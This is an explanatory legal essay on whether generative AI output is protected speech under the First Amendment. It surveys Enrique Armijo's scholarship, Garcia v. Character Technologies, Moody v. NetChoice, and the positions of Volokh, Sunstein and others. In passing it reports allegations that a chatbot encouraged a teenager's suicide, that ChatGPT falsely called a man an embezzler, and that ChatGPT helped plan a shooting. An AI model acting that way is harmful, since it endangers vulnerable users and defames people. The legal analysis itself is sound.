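# Enrique Armijo on whether generative AI outputs are protected speech

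## Who is Enrique Armijo, and what is the legal dispute about AI speech?

Enrique Armijo is a professor at Elon University School of Law in North Carolina and a scholar of the First Amendment, which bars the United States government from abridging the freedom of speech. According to his faculty page, Elon University's *Enrique Armijo*, he currently studies how new technologies, First Amendment doctrine and free speech interact. He holds fellowships at Yale Law School's Information Society Project and at research centers at the University of North Carolina and George Washington University. His project at George Washington concerns disinformation, lies and the First Amendment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Enrique Armijo*. Before joining Elon, he practiced at Covington & Burling in Washington, where he advised journalists, news organizations and trade associations on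 media law and worked on appeals, including a Supreme Court case about broadcast indecency.

One of the newest questions in his field is whether AI output, meaning the text, images or sound a generative model produces in response to a prompt, counts as speech under the First Amendment. If it does, states must meet the same tests to control what chatbots tell people as they would to control books, and families who sue over harmful conversations may lose before trial. If it does not, legislatures have much more freedom to regulate it. The digital-rights group EFF warns that a government could then ban chatbots that criticize the administration.

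### The rules a court applies

Lawyers split the question into coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether covered speech escapes a given law once a court has applied the relevant test. Speech is often covered but not protected. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, even though campaigning is plainly covered speech. A price-fixing agreement consists of words, but the First Amendment doesn't cover it.

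The test a court applies depends mostly on the kind of law. A content-based law, which applies to speech because of its subject or message, faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test. It must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest, and most laws that face this test fail. A rule that ignores content, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, faces a less demanding test.

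The government may punish a few categories of speech for their content, including defamation, true threats, fraud, obscenity and incitement (speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action). Even in these categories, the Constitution sets conditions. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

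These limits apply to private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for something they said. A chatbot company can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense against a parent's claim for damages.

Readers and listeners have their own First Amendment right to receive information. The standard example is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute restricting foreign mail. The statute required the Post Office to hold mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points to Justice William Brennan's concurring opinion. The senders were foreign governments with doubtful First Amendment claims, but the addressees had their own right to receive the mail, so a reader can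 have a right to a text even if its sender has none.

This becomes an argument for covering AI output if a chatbot takes the place of the foreign government. The obvious objection is that humans wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. Dobson Santiago accepts this difference but argues that the result never depended on it, and that a court need only ask whether what reached the user carried meaning.

### Whose right is it?

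The dispute is about the rights of the people who make and use AI models, since almost nobody in it thinks that the model itself has rights. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called a language model a tool, like a video camera. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, agreed that robots have no First Amendment rights.

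The developer, who trains the model or offers it to the public, may claim that building it is an expressive act. Barthold's examples were the choice of training data, whether the model has a sense of humor, and how strongly it pushes back when a user is wrong. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center partly agreed with him, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

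A user can be a speaker or a listener. Someone who prompts a model for a campaign leaflet and hands it out is a speaker using a tool, and Barthold compared restrictions on that tool to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer is a listener, as in *Lamont*. Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights, though Americans have a right to read him.

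It matters which of these people is in court because different laws burden different people. A duty to disclose facts about training data falls on the developer. A ban on making certain images restricts the user as a speaker, and damages for what a chatbot told a teenager involve the user as a listener. A ruling on one kind of law may decide little about the others.

### *Moody v. NetChoice* and Justice Barrett's question

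The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate what their users post. The Court vacated both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back because neither court had properly analyzed a facial challenge, which attacks a law across its whole range of applications. Justice Elena Kagan nonetheless wrote for the majority that a private party engages in expression when it compiles other people's speech into a product of its own. This is editorial discretion, the protected choice of a publisher or platform about what to include, exclude or arrange. Kagan added that a company that is not itself expressing anything cannot object on this ground to hosting the speech of others.

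Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out the owners' choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, tell it to remove "hateful" content, and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful. Her concurrence binds no court, and it addressed the sorting of posts written by people rather than text composed by a model.

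### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida, relied on that passage less than a year later. Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Conway's *Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts the facts as the plaintiff alleged them, because she had to take them as true at that stage.

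Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it days later and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot's reply encouraged him to, and he died by suicide moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for wrongful death and product liability, among other claims.

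The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, their motion relied on earlier cases in which courts had dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a suicide or a killing. Those cases included suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and over Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," Character A.I.'s lawyer wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. The motion also invoked the right of the company's users to receive speech.

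Conway ruled on May 21, 2025. She first held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, although a litigant ordinarily cannot assert someone else's. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge a sales restriction on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer, and she thought the company stood in a similar position toward its users.

The company still had to show that there was speech for those users to receive, and Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The defendants had compared chatbots to video-game characters and to social media, but in her view they had not explained how these were alike. The Supreme Court extended coverage to video games because games communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, and Conway wanted a comparable account of why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Applying Barrett's concurrence,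 she found that Character A.I.'s output looked more like the work of an AI tool that makes the choices itself than that of an algorithm carrying out its owner's choice. She added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat.

Conway also let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than its ideas or expressions. This distinction will be hard to maintain. When a chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking by generating intimate language, its design consists largely of what it tells him, as Dobson Santiago concedes while defending the distinction.

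After the order, the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". That goes further than Conway did, because she confined her refusal to "this stage" of the case. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE objected that Conway's analysis left out "the full array of rights-holders".

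The sharpest criticism came from the law professor Eric Goldman, who argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court could sensibly doubt only who the speaker is. He partly blamed the defense, which, as he read the order, had argued from the listeners' rights and so gave up stronger arguments about its own right to publish. He also called Barrett's concurrence "a slender reed".

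Goldman is right about the concurrence, but his definition assumes an answer to the question the parties were disputing, whether words without a human author count as speech. Conway's reasoning also has a problem. She accepted that listeners have rights of their own, but she tested those rights by asking Barrett's question of whether a human being on the speaker's side made a choice. Under the logic of *Lamont*, a listener's claim should not depend on the answer.

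The parties settled in January 2026, and no higher court considered the question. The order therefore remains one trial judge's refusal to decide, which other courts are free to disregard.

### Where the courts stand in December 2026

No appellate court appears to have issued a reasoned ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) reported in July that courts had given no definitive guidance, and the cases since then have been decided on other grounds.

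Defamation cases have raised related questions but have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. According to Dobson Santiago, the judge found no defamatory meaning, no proof of negligence or actual malice, and no recoverable damages. She used the rules that apply to any publisher and did not have to decide the First Amendment question. A pending suit by the activist Robby Starbuck against Google may test how a plaintiff proves actual malice when a model produced the words. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory "sensational".

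States have had mixed results in defending their AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes. He struck down one of them, AB 2655, under Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the First Amendment question, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represented the lead plaintiff. The challengers were people and platforms publishing AI-made material, so the case concerns users as speakers more than it concerns chatbots.

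Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, though according to Lawfare he cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case develops. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The most recent appellate order concerns a Minnesota law on AI-generated images. Since August 1, 2026, the law has barred developers and others from letting users make realistic pictures that add an intimate body part to an identifiable person's photo. xAI challenged it as a content-based restriction on speech. The district judge denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had shown no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether its speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2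 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Appeals judges normally weigh the chance of success before pausing a law, which may encourage xAI, but the one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

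Barrett's doubts about automation have come up again in social media litigation. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected and recommending it as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which harshly criticizes the decision. If other courts accept that distinction, developers will find it harder to claim the editorial discretion of platforms for systems that generate their own text.

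The question that Conway left open is now before another federal court in Florida. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, responded in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

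## What has Armijo said about AI outputs, developers and users?

Armijo appears to have taken no public position on whether AI output is protected speech, or on what rights the developers and users of generative models have. In September 2025, four months after Conway's order, he took part in a symposium on the First Amendment held by Elon's law review. John Browning, a retired judge, spoke there about chatbots that defame people and suggested suing their makers under product liability law. Armijo moderated a different panel, on First Amendment litigation, whose speakers discussed libel and the rights of the press, according to Elon University's *Elon Law speaker* (2025).

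Armijo has written about AI that moderates social media and, in an article on silent music and abstract art, about what makes anything "speech" in the constitutional sense. Both subjects bear on whether generative AI outputs are protected speech. But neither work concerns AI-generated text, so any conclusion drawn from them is an inference, not his stated view.

### AI that moderates other people's speech

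Armijo came closest to the subject in *Speech Regulation by Algorithm*, a 2021 article in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal*. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that AI was the key to solving Facebook's moderation problems because algorithms would detect and remove posts that broke the company's rules before other users saw them. Armijo argued that a private company's moderation of speech by algorithm is itself protected speech, so the First Amendment bars the government from regulating it. On this view, users whose posts an AI removes have no better claim against the platform than they would if a person had removed them.

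He nonetheless thought that this kind of filtering looked a lot like censorship. It works much like a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. Users get no notice and no reasons that a layperson could understand. AI filters also remove more speech than they should, and a law that did so would normally be unconstitutional. Armijo therefore wanted users to have many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment requires governments to provide. If his main argument is right, it is hard to see how a legislature could impose those rights, so platforms would presumably have to adopt them voluntarily.

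Armijo had in effect answered yes to Barrett's question about AI moderation three years before she raised it in *Moody*. However, he described a system that enforces rules a company has written, whereas Barrett's doubts were about a model that itself determines what "hateful" means.

The safest inference from this article is that if a platform speaks when its AI blocks a post, a developer probably also speaks when its software blocks a prompt or withholds an answer. A law that forbade chatbots to refuse political questions would then face the same objection as the Texas and Florida laws. A user whose prompt the chatbot refused would have no First Amendment claim against the company, though Armijo would probably want the company to tell the user that it had refused and why.

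The inference doesn't extend to the answers a chatbot does give. AEI drew this distinction in discussing *Garcia*, which concerned words "produced anew" by a model rather than the removal of someone else's words. The dispute over chatbots is about whether their output is speech at all, whereas moderation cases are about who controls posts, such as those on Facebook, that everyone accepts are speech.

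### A theory of coverage based on choice

Armijo's older work is more useful for that question. *The Freedom of Non-Speech* (Armijo 2018) reviews a book by the law professors Mark Tushnet, Alan Chen and Joseph Blocher on why the First Amendment covers instrumental music, abstract painting and nonsense verse. Armijo agreed with them that the Supreme Court neglects coverage. In three cases from 2010 and 2011, he counted more than three times as many pages on protection as on coverage, leaving aside one dissent. In the video-game case, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the majority spent about half a page on whether the First Amendment covers games, which California had conceded. The defendants in *Garcia* relied on that decision when they compared chatbots to video games, though it contains little discussion of the question Conway wanted answered.

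Armijo's main example is John Cage's *4′33″*. At its first performance in 1952, the pianist David Tudor sat at a piano for four minutes and 33 seconds and played nothing. The audience heard wind, rain on the roof and, eventually, people talking and walking out. The piece has no words or notes, but Cage chose silence because he wanted people to listen to the sounds around them. Armijo writes that the First Amendment applies to "expressive choices, not the outputs of those choices", so it covers Cage's decision. The article isn't about computers, and by "outputs" he means works of art.

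Armijo borrows the idea from other constitutional rights. The right to decide whether to marry or have a child includes the right to decide against it, and in his view freedom of speech likewise covers deciding what to say, how to say it and whether to speak.

It follows that coverage can't depend on the audience. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court asked whether a speaker intended a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. Armijo objects that artists often have no particular message, and that audiences may miss the message when there is one. When Marcel Duchamp presented a urinal as a sculpture in 1917, perhaps everyone else saw only a urinal. A test based on the audience's understanding would have left the work uncovered when it most needed protection from censors. Armijo also points to the unreleased recordings in the musician Prince's vault,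 which a state plainly could not suppress even though the public has never heard them.

This argument is persuasive about art, where a human being made the work and only its meaning is in doubt. A chatbot's sentences usually have a clear meaning, but it is uncertain whether anyone chose them. Armijo developed his theory to extend coverage to works that the *Spence* test might leave out, and he did not discuss using it to deny coverage to plain English.

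### What developers could claim

The theory could give developers considerable protection. Armijo finds expressive choices in details as small as whether to run a guitar riff through a fuzz pedal. By the same reasoning, the First Amendment would cover the design choices Barthold listed, such as whether a model has a sense of humor.

Individual answers are a harder case, because a developer doesn't choose what its model will tell a particular user and usually can't predict it. A developer could compare itself to Cage, who created conditions in *4′33″* for people to hear unplanned sounds such as rain. But Armijo's theory covers Cage's decision to present those sounds without making the rain his speech. By analogy, the First Amendment would cover the decision to build a model that talks freely, but the status of each sentence would remain open. Armijo's theory also doesn't settle whether damages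 for one answer burden the decision to offer the model, which a court would still have to decide.

His limits on coverage create another problem for developers. Almost any act can express something, so he proposes asking whether the act was "primarily intended as communicative". He distinguishes wearing a "Yankees Suck" T-shirt from selling one outside Fenway Park, the Boston baseball stadium. The seller he imagines believes the message but mainly wants money, so a city can make him get a peddler's license, or even ban him under a law that applies to all vendors, without raising a First Amendment question.

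A company that sells chatbot subscriptions looks rather like the T-shirt seller. But so does a newspaper, and Armijo admits that denying coverage to speech for profit would exclude all commercial speech and most corporate political speech. He offers the test to get courts to ask about coverage, not as a complete answer. At most, one can infer that he would be more comfortable with general rules, such as a requirement that all apps check users' ages, than with a law about what chatbots may say.

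Armijo is more definite about disclosure, warning that companies with a strong right to stay silent could use it to challenge food labels and other ordinary regulation. He suggests that courts distinguish between forcing someone to speak who wanted to communicate something through silence and requiring disclosure because silence would significantly harm people by keeping them ignorant, as when a seller hides facts about a house. California's law on training data, which xAI is challenging, looks more like the house sale, because a company that hides its data from competitors isn't sending anyone a message. Armijo's approach would therefore seem to favor the state, provided that the public has a real need for the information.

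### What users could claim

Users have the stronger case when they are speakers. Someone who asks a model for several versions of a leaflet, picks one and hands it out has made expressive choices at each step. The case is harder to make for a user who types a short prompt and publishes whatever comes back. Armijo accepts that the First Amendment covers automatic writing, in which authors give up deliberate control of their words, and the cut-up poems inspired by William Burroughs. Burroughs cut a page into quarters and rearranged them without knowing how the new page would read. If his choice of method was enough for First Amendment coverage, a user's choice to prompt a model and publish the result should be too.

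Coverage would not protect every use. Armijo leaves most speech that commits a crime outside the First Amendment, because its main purpose is private gain or an invasion of someone else's autonomy that criminal law forbids. Generating a fake nude of a classmate to humiliate her might be such speech. If so, a ban on making fake nudes would raise no First Amendment question as applied to the person who made it, though it might as applied to a satirist.

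The theory protects users less as listeners. Armijo writes that listener-based theories "inevitably fail" to explain why the First Amendment covers abstract art, because they depend on the effect on the audience and not on the speaker's intent. To claim protection for reading a chatbot's answer, a user would then need to identify a person whose expressive choice produced it. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from *Lamont*, which Eugene Volokh, a leading free-speech scholar, applies to AI in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*.

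But Armijo was making a different point, that an artist does not lose coverage when the audience fails to understand the work. One can agree with him and still think readers have their own right to receive words, whoever or whatever produced them.

His later chapter, "Online Must-Carry in Comparative Perspective", considers how far the Texas and Florida platform laws fit with international human rights law, which protects the right to receive information. It also compares how other countries balance the rights of platforms with those of their users, according to Elon University's *Elon Law professor contributes chapter to leading free speech volume*. This shows that he takes listeners' interests seriously, but it falls well short of supporting an American constitutional right to receive a chatbot's output, because the chapter concerns posts by people and international law may protect listeners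 in ways that the First Amendment does not.

### Lawsuits and government pressure

Armijo has also written about liability for harmful online speech. In a 2019 newspaper column, he criticized a plan to crack down on social media content and explained websites' immunity under Section 230, according to ExpertFile's *The wrong way to fix social media* (2019). The title of a longer article by Armijo, *Reasonableness as Censorship*, suggests that he objects to making platforms' legal position depend on whether they moderate reasonably. A similar objection could apply to negligence suits against chatbot companies, in which a jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. But it would work only if the output is covered speech, because applying a standard of care to something that isn't speech can't be censorship.

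Armijo doesn't oppose all liability for speech. In an essay about false statements after public tragedies, quoted by ExpertFile, he argued that defamation law "needs modernizing" to meet the needs of the people harmed. That suggests some sympathy for plaintiffs like Mark Walters, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was the speaker when ChatGPT made up the embezzlement accusation.

Armijo has also written about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech. He took part in a 2022 Federalist Society panel on whether the executive branch's "soft power" threatens free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published two of his essays on the lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts. He called the law on jawboning "unambiguous" in the title of one. The other, written with Derek Bambauer, is about *Murthy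 v. Missouri*, as the case was called at the Supreme Court. Its summary reports "not much progress" on the puzzle of jawboning. The Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

Officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company, for instance by threatening its government contracts unless its chatbot stopped criticizing the president. The company would have a jawboning claim only if the First Amendment covered what the officials wanted to change. Under Armijo's theory of choice, the company might not have to prove that every answer is speech, because the officials would be trying to change how it trains its model. His work supports a developer's First Amendment claim most strongly for training decisions.

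## How does his view compare with Volokh's case for protection?

Unlike Armijo, Eugene Volokh has written directly about AI output, and he argues that the First Amendment generally protects it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a short article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) accept that AI models have no rights of their own. They base their argument on the rights of the developers who create the model, the users who read its output, and the users who write or make something with it.

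Suppose a state bans AI outputs that criticize its governor, whether true or false, but allows praise. Volokh and colleagues briefly discuss a state law of this kind. The Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024) analyzes a similar ban, on negative statements about the president, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*.

### The developer's claim

The state would presumably fine the developer, which makes the developer the obvious party to sue. Volokh and colleagues compare the developer to a newspaper publisher, who shapes the paper by hiring reporters and setting newsroom procedures. The developer instead selects training data and then adjusts the model in response to human feedback, but they think this difference in method shouldn't change the constitutional analysis.

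Volokh and his coauthors then raise doubts about their own comparison. Corporations do many things that affect what they say, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of them. Also, often no one at an AI company has written or seen the disputed text. The law professor Dan Burk likens AI output to patterns in clouds, where people find meaning that nobody put there. They think Burk goes too far, because developers build models to produce text that people understand. They consider a company's First Amendment claim stronger when a small group carefully tunes a model to reflect its own views. The claim would be weaker for a company whose general-purpose chatbot happens to criticize the governor, and they concede that the question "may thus be hard".

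*Moody* made the case for protection harder. Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that four justices in that case (Barrett, Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch) suggested AI moderation decisions may deserve less protection than human ones.

Barthold (2026) is much more confident in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He treats a developer's choices about training and guardrails as editorial discretion. He cites *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) in response to the objection that nobody chose the particular answer. The Supreme Court held that the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could exclude a gay group, although they had let everyone else march. Barthold argues that the organizers would have had First Amendment rights even if they had excluded nobody. He adds that Jackson Pollock didn't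 know exactly where his paint would fall. For Barthold, any human choice in the process is enough if the end product is expressive.

The Pollock example is weaker than it looks because Pollock could see the finished canvas before he exhibited it, whereas nobody at an AI company normally reads an answer before the user does. *Hurley* also differs from the AI case because the marchers were people with messages of their own.

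Barthold has better evidence from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, which promptly made different choices. The episode suggests that developers can steer what a model produces on a given subject. The governor's law would make them retrain or filter the model until it stopped criticizing one politician. The developer's best argument is therefore that the law would override its decision about how the model behaves, even if nobody at the company had chosen a single sentence about the governor.

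### The reader's claim

Volokh and colleagues put more weight on users' rights because a user's claim doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company meant to say anything. If a chatbot refuses to answer a voter's question about the governor's record, she loses access to an argument she might have found persuasive. The usual justifications for free speech, such as democratic self-government and the search for truth, apply to people who weigh arguments as well as to those who make them.

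They also point to speech whose speakers have doubtful rights or none, such as advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda, which courts have protected largely for the audience's sake. Like Barthold, they also cite the works of dead authors. Evelyn Mary Aswad follows the same ranking when she summarizes the debate in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). She says supporters of protection rely "at the very least" on users' rights, and she treats developers' rights as a separate issue.

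Lawrence Lessig, another Harvard law professor, objects that having an audience is not enough for protection. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens, even though Americans could have heard their views. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* rests on special rules about foreigners' participation in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact.

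Sunstein relies on the audience's rights because he finds problems with the alternatives. A court could hold that the First Amendment forbids laws against criticism no matter who or what is speaking, but it would still need to identify a person whose rights the law violated. It could rely on the rights of the people who built the AI, but that argument gets weaker as the AI acts more independently. Sunstein writes that a government that silenced Frankenstein's monster probably wouldn't violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

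He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) for the rights of listeners. In that case, American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court agreed that the case involved the professors' own First Amendment rights but ruled for the government. Barthold, who also defends listeners' rights, calls the case "a wash" and leaves it off his list of precedents. *Lamont* is the better authority because the addressee won. Sunstein himself says it is unanswered whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI.

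Daniel Lyons of AEI, in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), thinks courts needn't look for a human speaker at all. He relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. The Court protected the games even though players help determine what happens on the screen, including exchanges with computer-controlled characters. Lyons concludes that expression need not come from a human at the moment it is uttered to be protected, as long as it communicates something. He adds that courts protect flag burning, which uses no words, so it would be strange to deny protection to actual words.

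*Brown* supports him less than he suggests. Players made choices within games whose dialogue and plot people had written. Lyons is right that the decision doesn't require a human author, but the Court had no reason to consider words without one.

### The claim of a user who speaks

Suppose a volunteer for the governor's opponent asks a model to draft a leaflet about the governor's broken promises, then edits and prints it. The ban would take away her tool. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public. A camera doesn't speak, but its owner can show the recording to others. Volokh and colleagues answer the objection that no human composed the model's draft by saying that a camera isn't human either, and that a user decides what to ask a model much as a camera's owner decides what to film.

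Sunstein agrees that the law would be regulating a person who uses AI as a tool. Of the arguments against the ban, this one extends existing law the least, but it protects fewer conversations. A voter who reads an answer without publishing anything still has to rely on her rights as a reader.

### Which test applies

The governor's law is viewpoint-based because it forbids one side of a debate and permits the other. Sunstein calls the rule against such laws "close to irrebuttable", so the state would almost certainly lose.

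If the state instead banned chatbots from discussing the governor at all, the law would be content-based but neutral between viewpoints. It would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. If the legislature's real purpose was to stop criticism, Sunstein would treat the law as viewpoint-based anyway.

A content-neutral law must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave people ample other ways to communicate. Sunstein expects courts to uphold a public university's ban on using language models in exams and to strike down a law that let people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 p.m.

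Some laws are hard to classify as content-based or content-neutral. Sunstein would treat a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral because it depends on how someone made the image rather than what it conveys. Minnesota's law on nudified photos seems content-based, as xAI argues, because it applies only to pictures that show certain body parts.

The governor would have more control over chatbots that the state itself uses. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies to models used by the federal government, and Barthold thinks it may be constitutional because a government can control its own speech. He thinks it would be unconstitutional if it covered language models in general.

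### What liability remains

The governor could still sue for defamation if a chatbot falsely reported that he had taken bribes. Volokh explains that showing the statement to one user counts as publishing it. A general warning that the model makes mistakes wouldn't protect the company, just as "rumor has it" doesn't protect a person who repeats a slander. Section 230 wouldn't protect the company either, because the model composed the statement itself.

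As a public official, the governor would have to prove actual malice, which is difficult when a model generated the false accusation. But if he told the company that the accusation was false and it took no reasonable steps to keep the model from repeating it, he might win a suit over a later repetition. A private citizen might need to show only negligence, for instance that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the error.

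Liability for physical harm is less certain. Volokh cites a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, a suit against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that had allegedly misled readers about deadly species. He thinks a chatbot company might still be liable if it knew its model was giving specific false information and took no reasonable steps to stop it.

Sunstein would allow legislatures to act before anyone sues. In his view, they could probably require developers to keep their models from spreading libel, extortion, false advertising and other unprotected speech. But a criminal law that simply banned all "unprotected" speech might be too vague.

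Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, keeps the usual exceptions for unprotected speech. He also thinks well-designed rules on privacy, disclosure and age checks could survive. But he would have applied strict scrutiny to the claims in *Garcia* because the alleged harm came from what the chatbot said. He rates their chances as "dim", so his exceptions would do little to help most families who sue over a suicide. Barthold is open to a suit alleging that a chatbot affirmatively facilitated the suicide, but he wants a high standard of proof.

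### Armijo's position on these points

The best basis for comparison is Armijo's 2021 article *Reasonableness as Censorship*, which concerns social media platforms and came out before ChatGPT.

On developers, Armijo wrote that the First Amendment protects "human speakers and authors, not machines", but that "all algorithms begin with human authors". He argues that a moderation algorithm expresses the message of the people who wrote it because it applies the platform's terms of service. His position is close to Barthold's, and he is more confident in it than Volokh and colleagues are in theirs. But Armijo also described AI as "a decision-assistance tool, not a decision-making tool", which poorly fits a model that writes a paragraph about the governor that nobody at the company anticipated.

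Armijo also argued that scholars who call algorithms biased must be assuming that algorithms are speech, because bias is expressive. Barthold makes a similar argument about the anger at Google's image generator. Armijo's argument doesn't work as a general rule, because a program that screens loan applications can be biased without communicating an idea to anyone.

Armijo's work offers less support for the argument that AI outputs should be protected for their readers' sake. He wrote in a footnote that the traditional justifications for free speech, including democratic self-government, also support protecting "algorithmic speech". Volokh and his coauthors use some of the same justifications to defend readers. Armijo also wanted governments to respond to disinformation by giving listeners more information, not less. But he criticized listener-based theories in 2018, which is a reason to doubt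 that he would consider a reader's interest enough to protect words with no human author. He would also object to the part of Lyons's argument that uses the *Spence* test, which he rejects.

Armijo is closer to Volokh on people who use technology to speak. He ended his article with Diamond Reynolds, who livestreamed on Facebook after a police officer shot her boyfriend, Philando Castile. He credited smartphones and social media with exposing police violence that had received little attention, whereas Volokh and his coauthors rely on court decisions about recording the police. But Armijo was defending platforms' immunity, not a right to use AI.

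Armijo seems to have directly discussed protection for only one kind of AI-made content, deepfakes, and his main example, a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, could be made without generative AI. He suggested that obvious fakes have the better case for protection because they resemble humor or satire. He recognized compelling interests in limiting the harm deepfakes do to elections and reputations, but he preferred labels to punishment and thought the government might be able to require platforms to apply them. Volokh and colleagues are also open to some disclosure rules for AI output, because readers benefit from more information.

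Armijo and Volokh may disagree about negligence. Volokh thinks some AI companies could be liable for defamation because they designed their models carelessly. Armijo argued that a duty to moderate "reasonably" would make platforms remove lawful speech. He also opposed strict product liability for platforms, citing *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew its contents. But a company whose own model wrote a false statement is not much like a bookseller who hasn't read every book on the shelves, so Armijo's objection to negligence suits against platforms may not extend to chatbots.

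## How does his view compare with Salib's case against protection?

Peter Salib reaches the opposite conclusion from Volokh in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, and he wants governments to be able to stop models from helping people build weapons or attack computer systems. He argues that nobody can write a law requiring safe code, because a model's code develops during training and no one understands it well enough to predict what it will do. He concludes that safety laws must regulate models' outputs, and that these laws would face the strictest constitutional tests if the outputs were protected speech.

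Salib argues that AI output is protected speech only if it is the speech of someone with First Amendment rights, and he rules out each possible speaker.

### The search for a speaker

Salib agrees with Volokh that the model itself has no rights, because being a capable speaker is not enough to have them. He compares the model to a Belgian professor, who can seek the truth and contribute to public debate as well as an American can but has no First Amendment rights while abroad. He allows that the law could change, but says courts would then face strange questions, such as whether every copy of GPT-4 should also get a vote.

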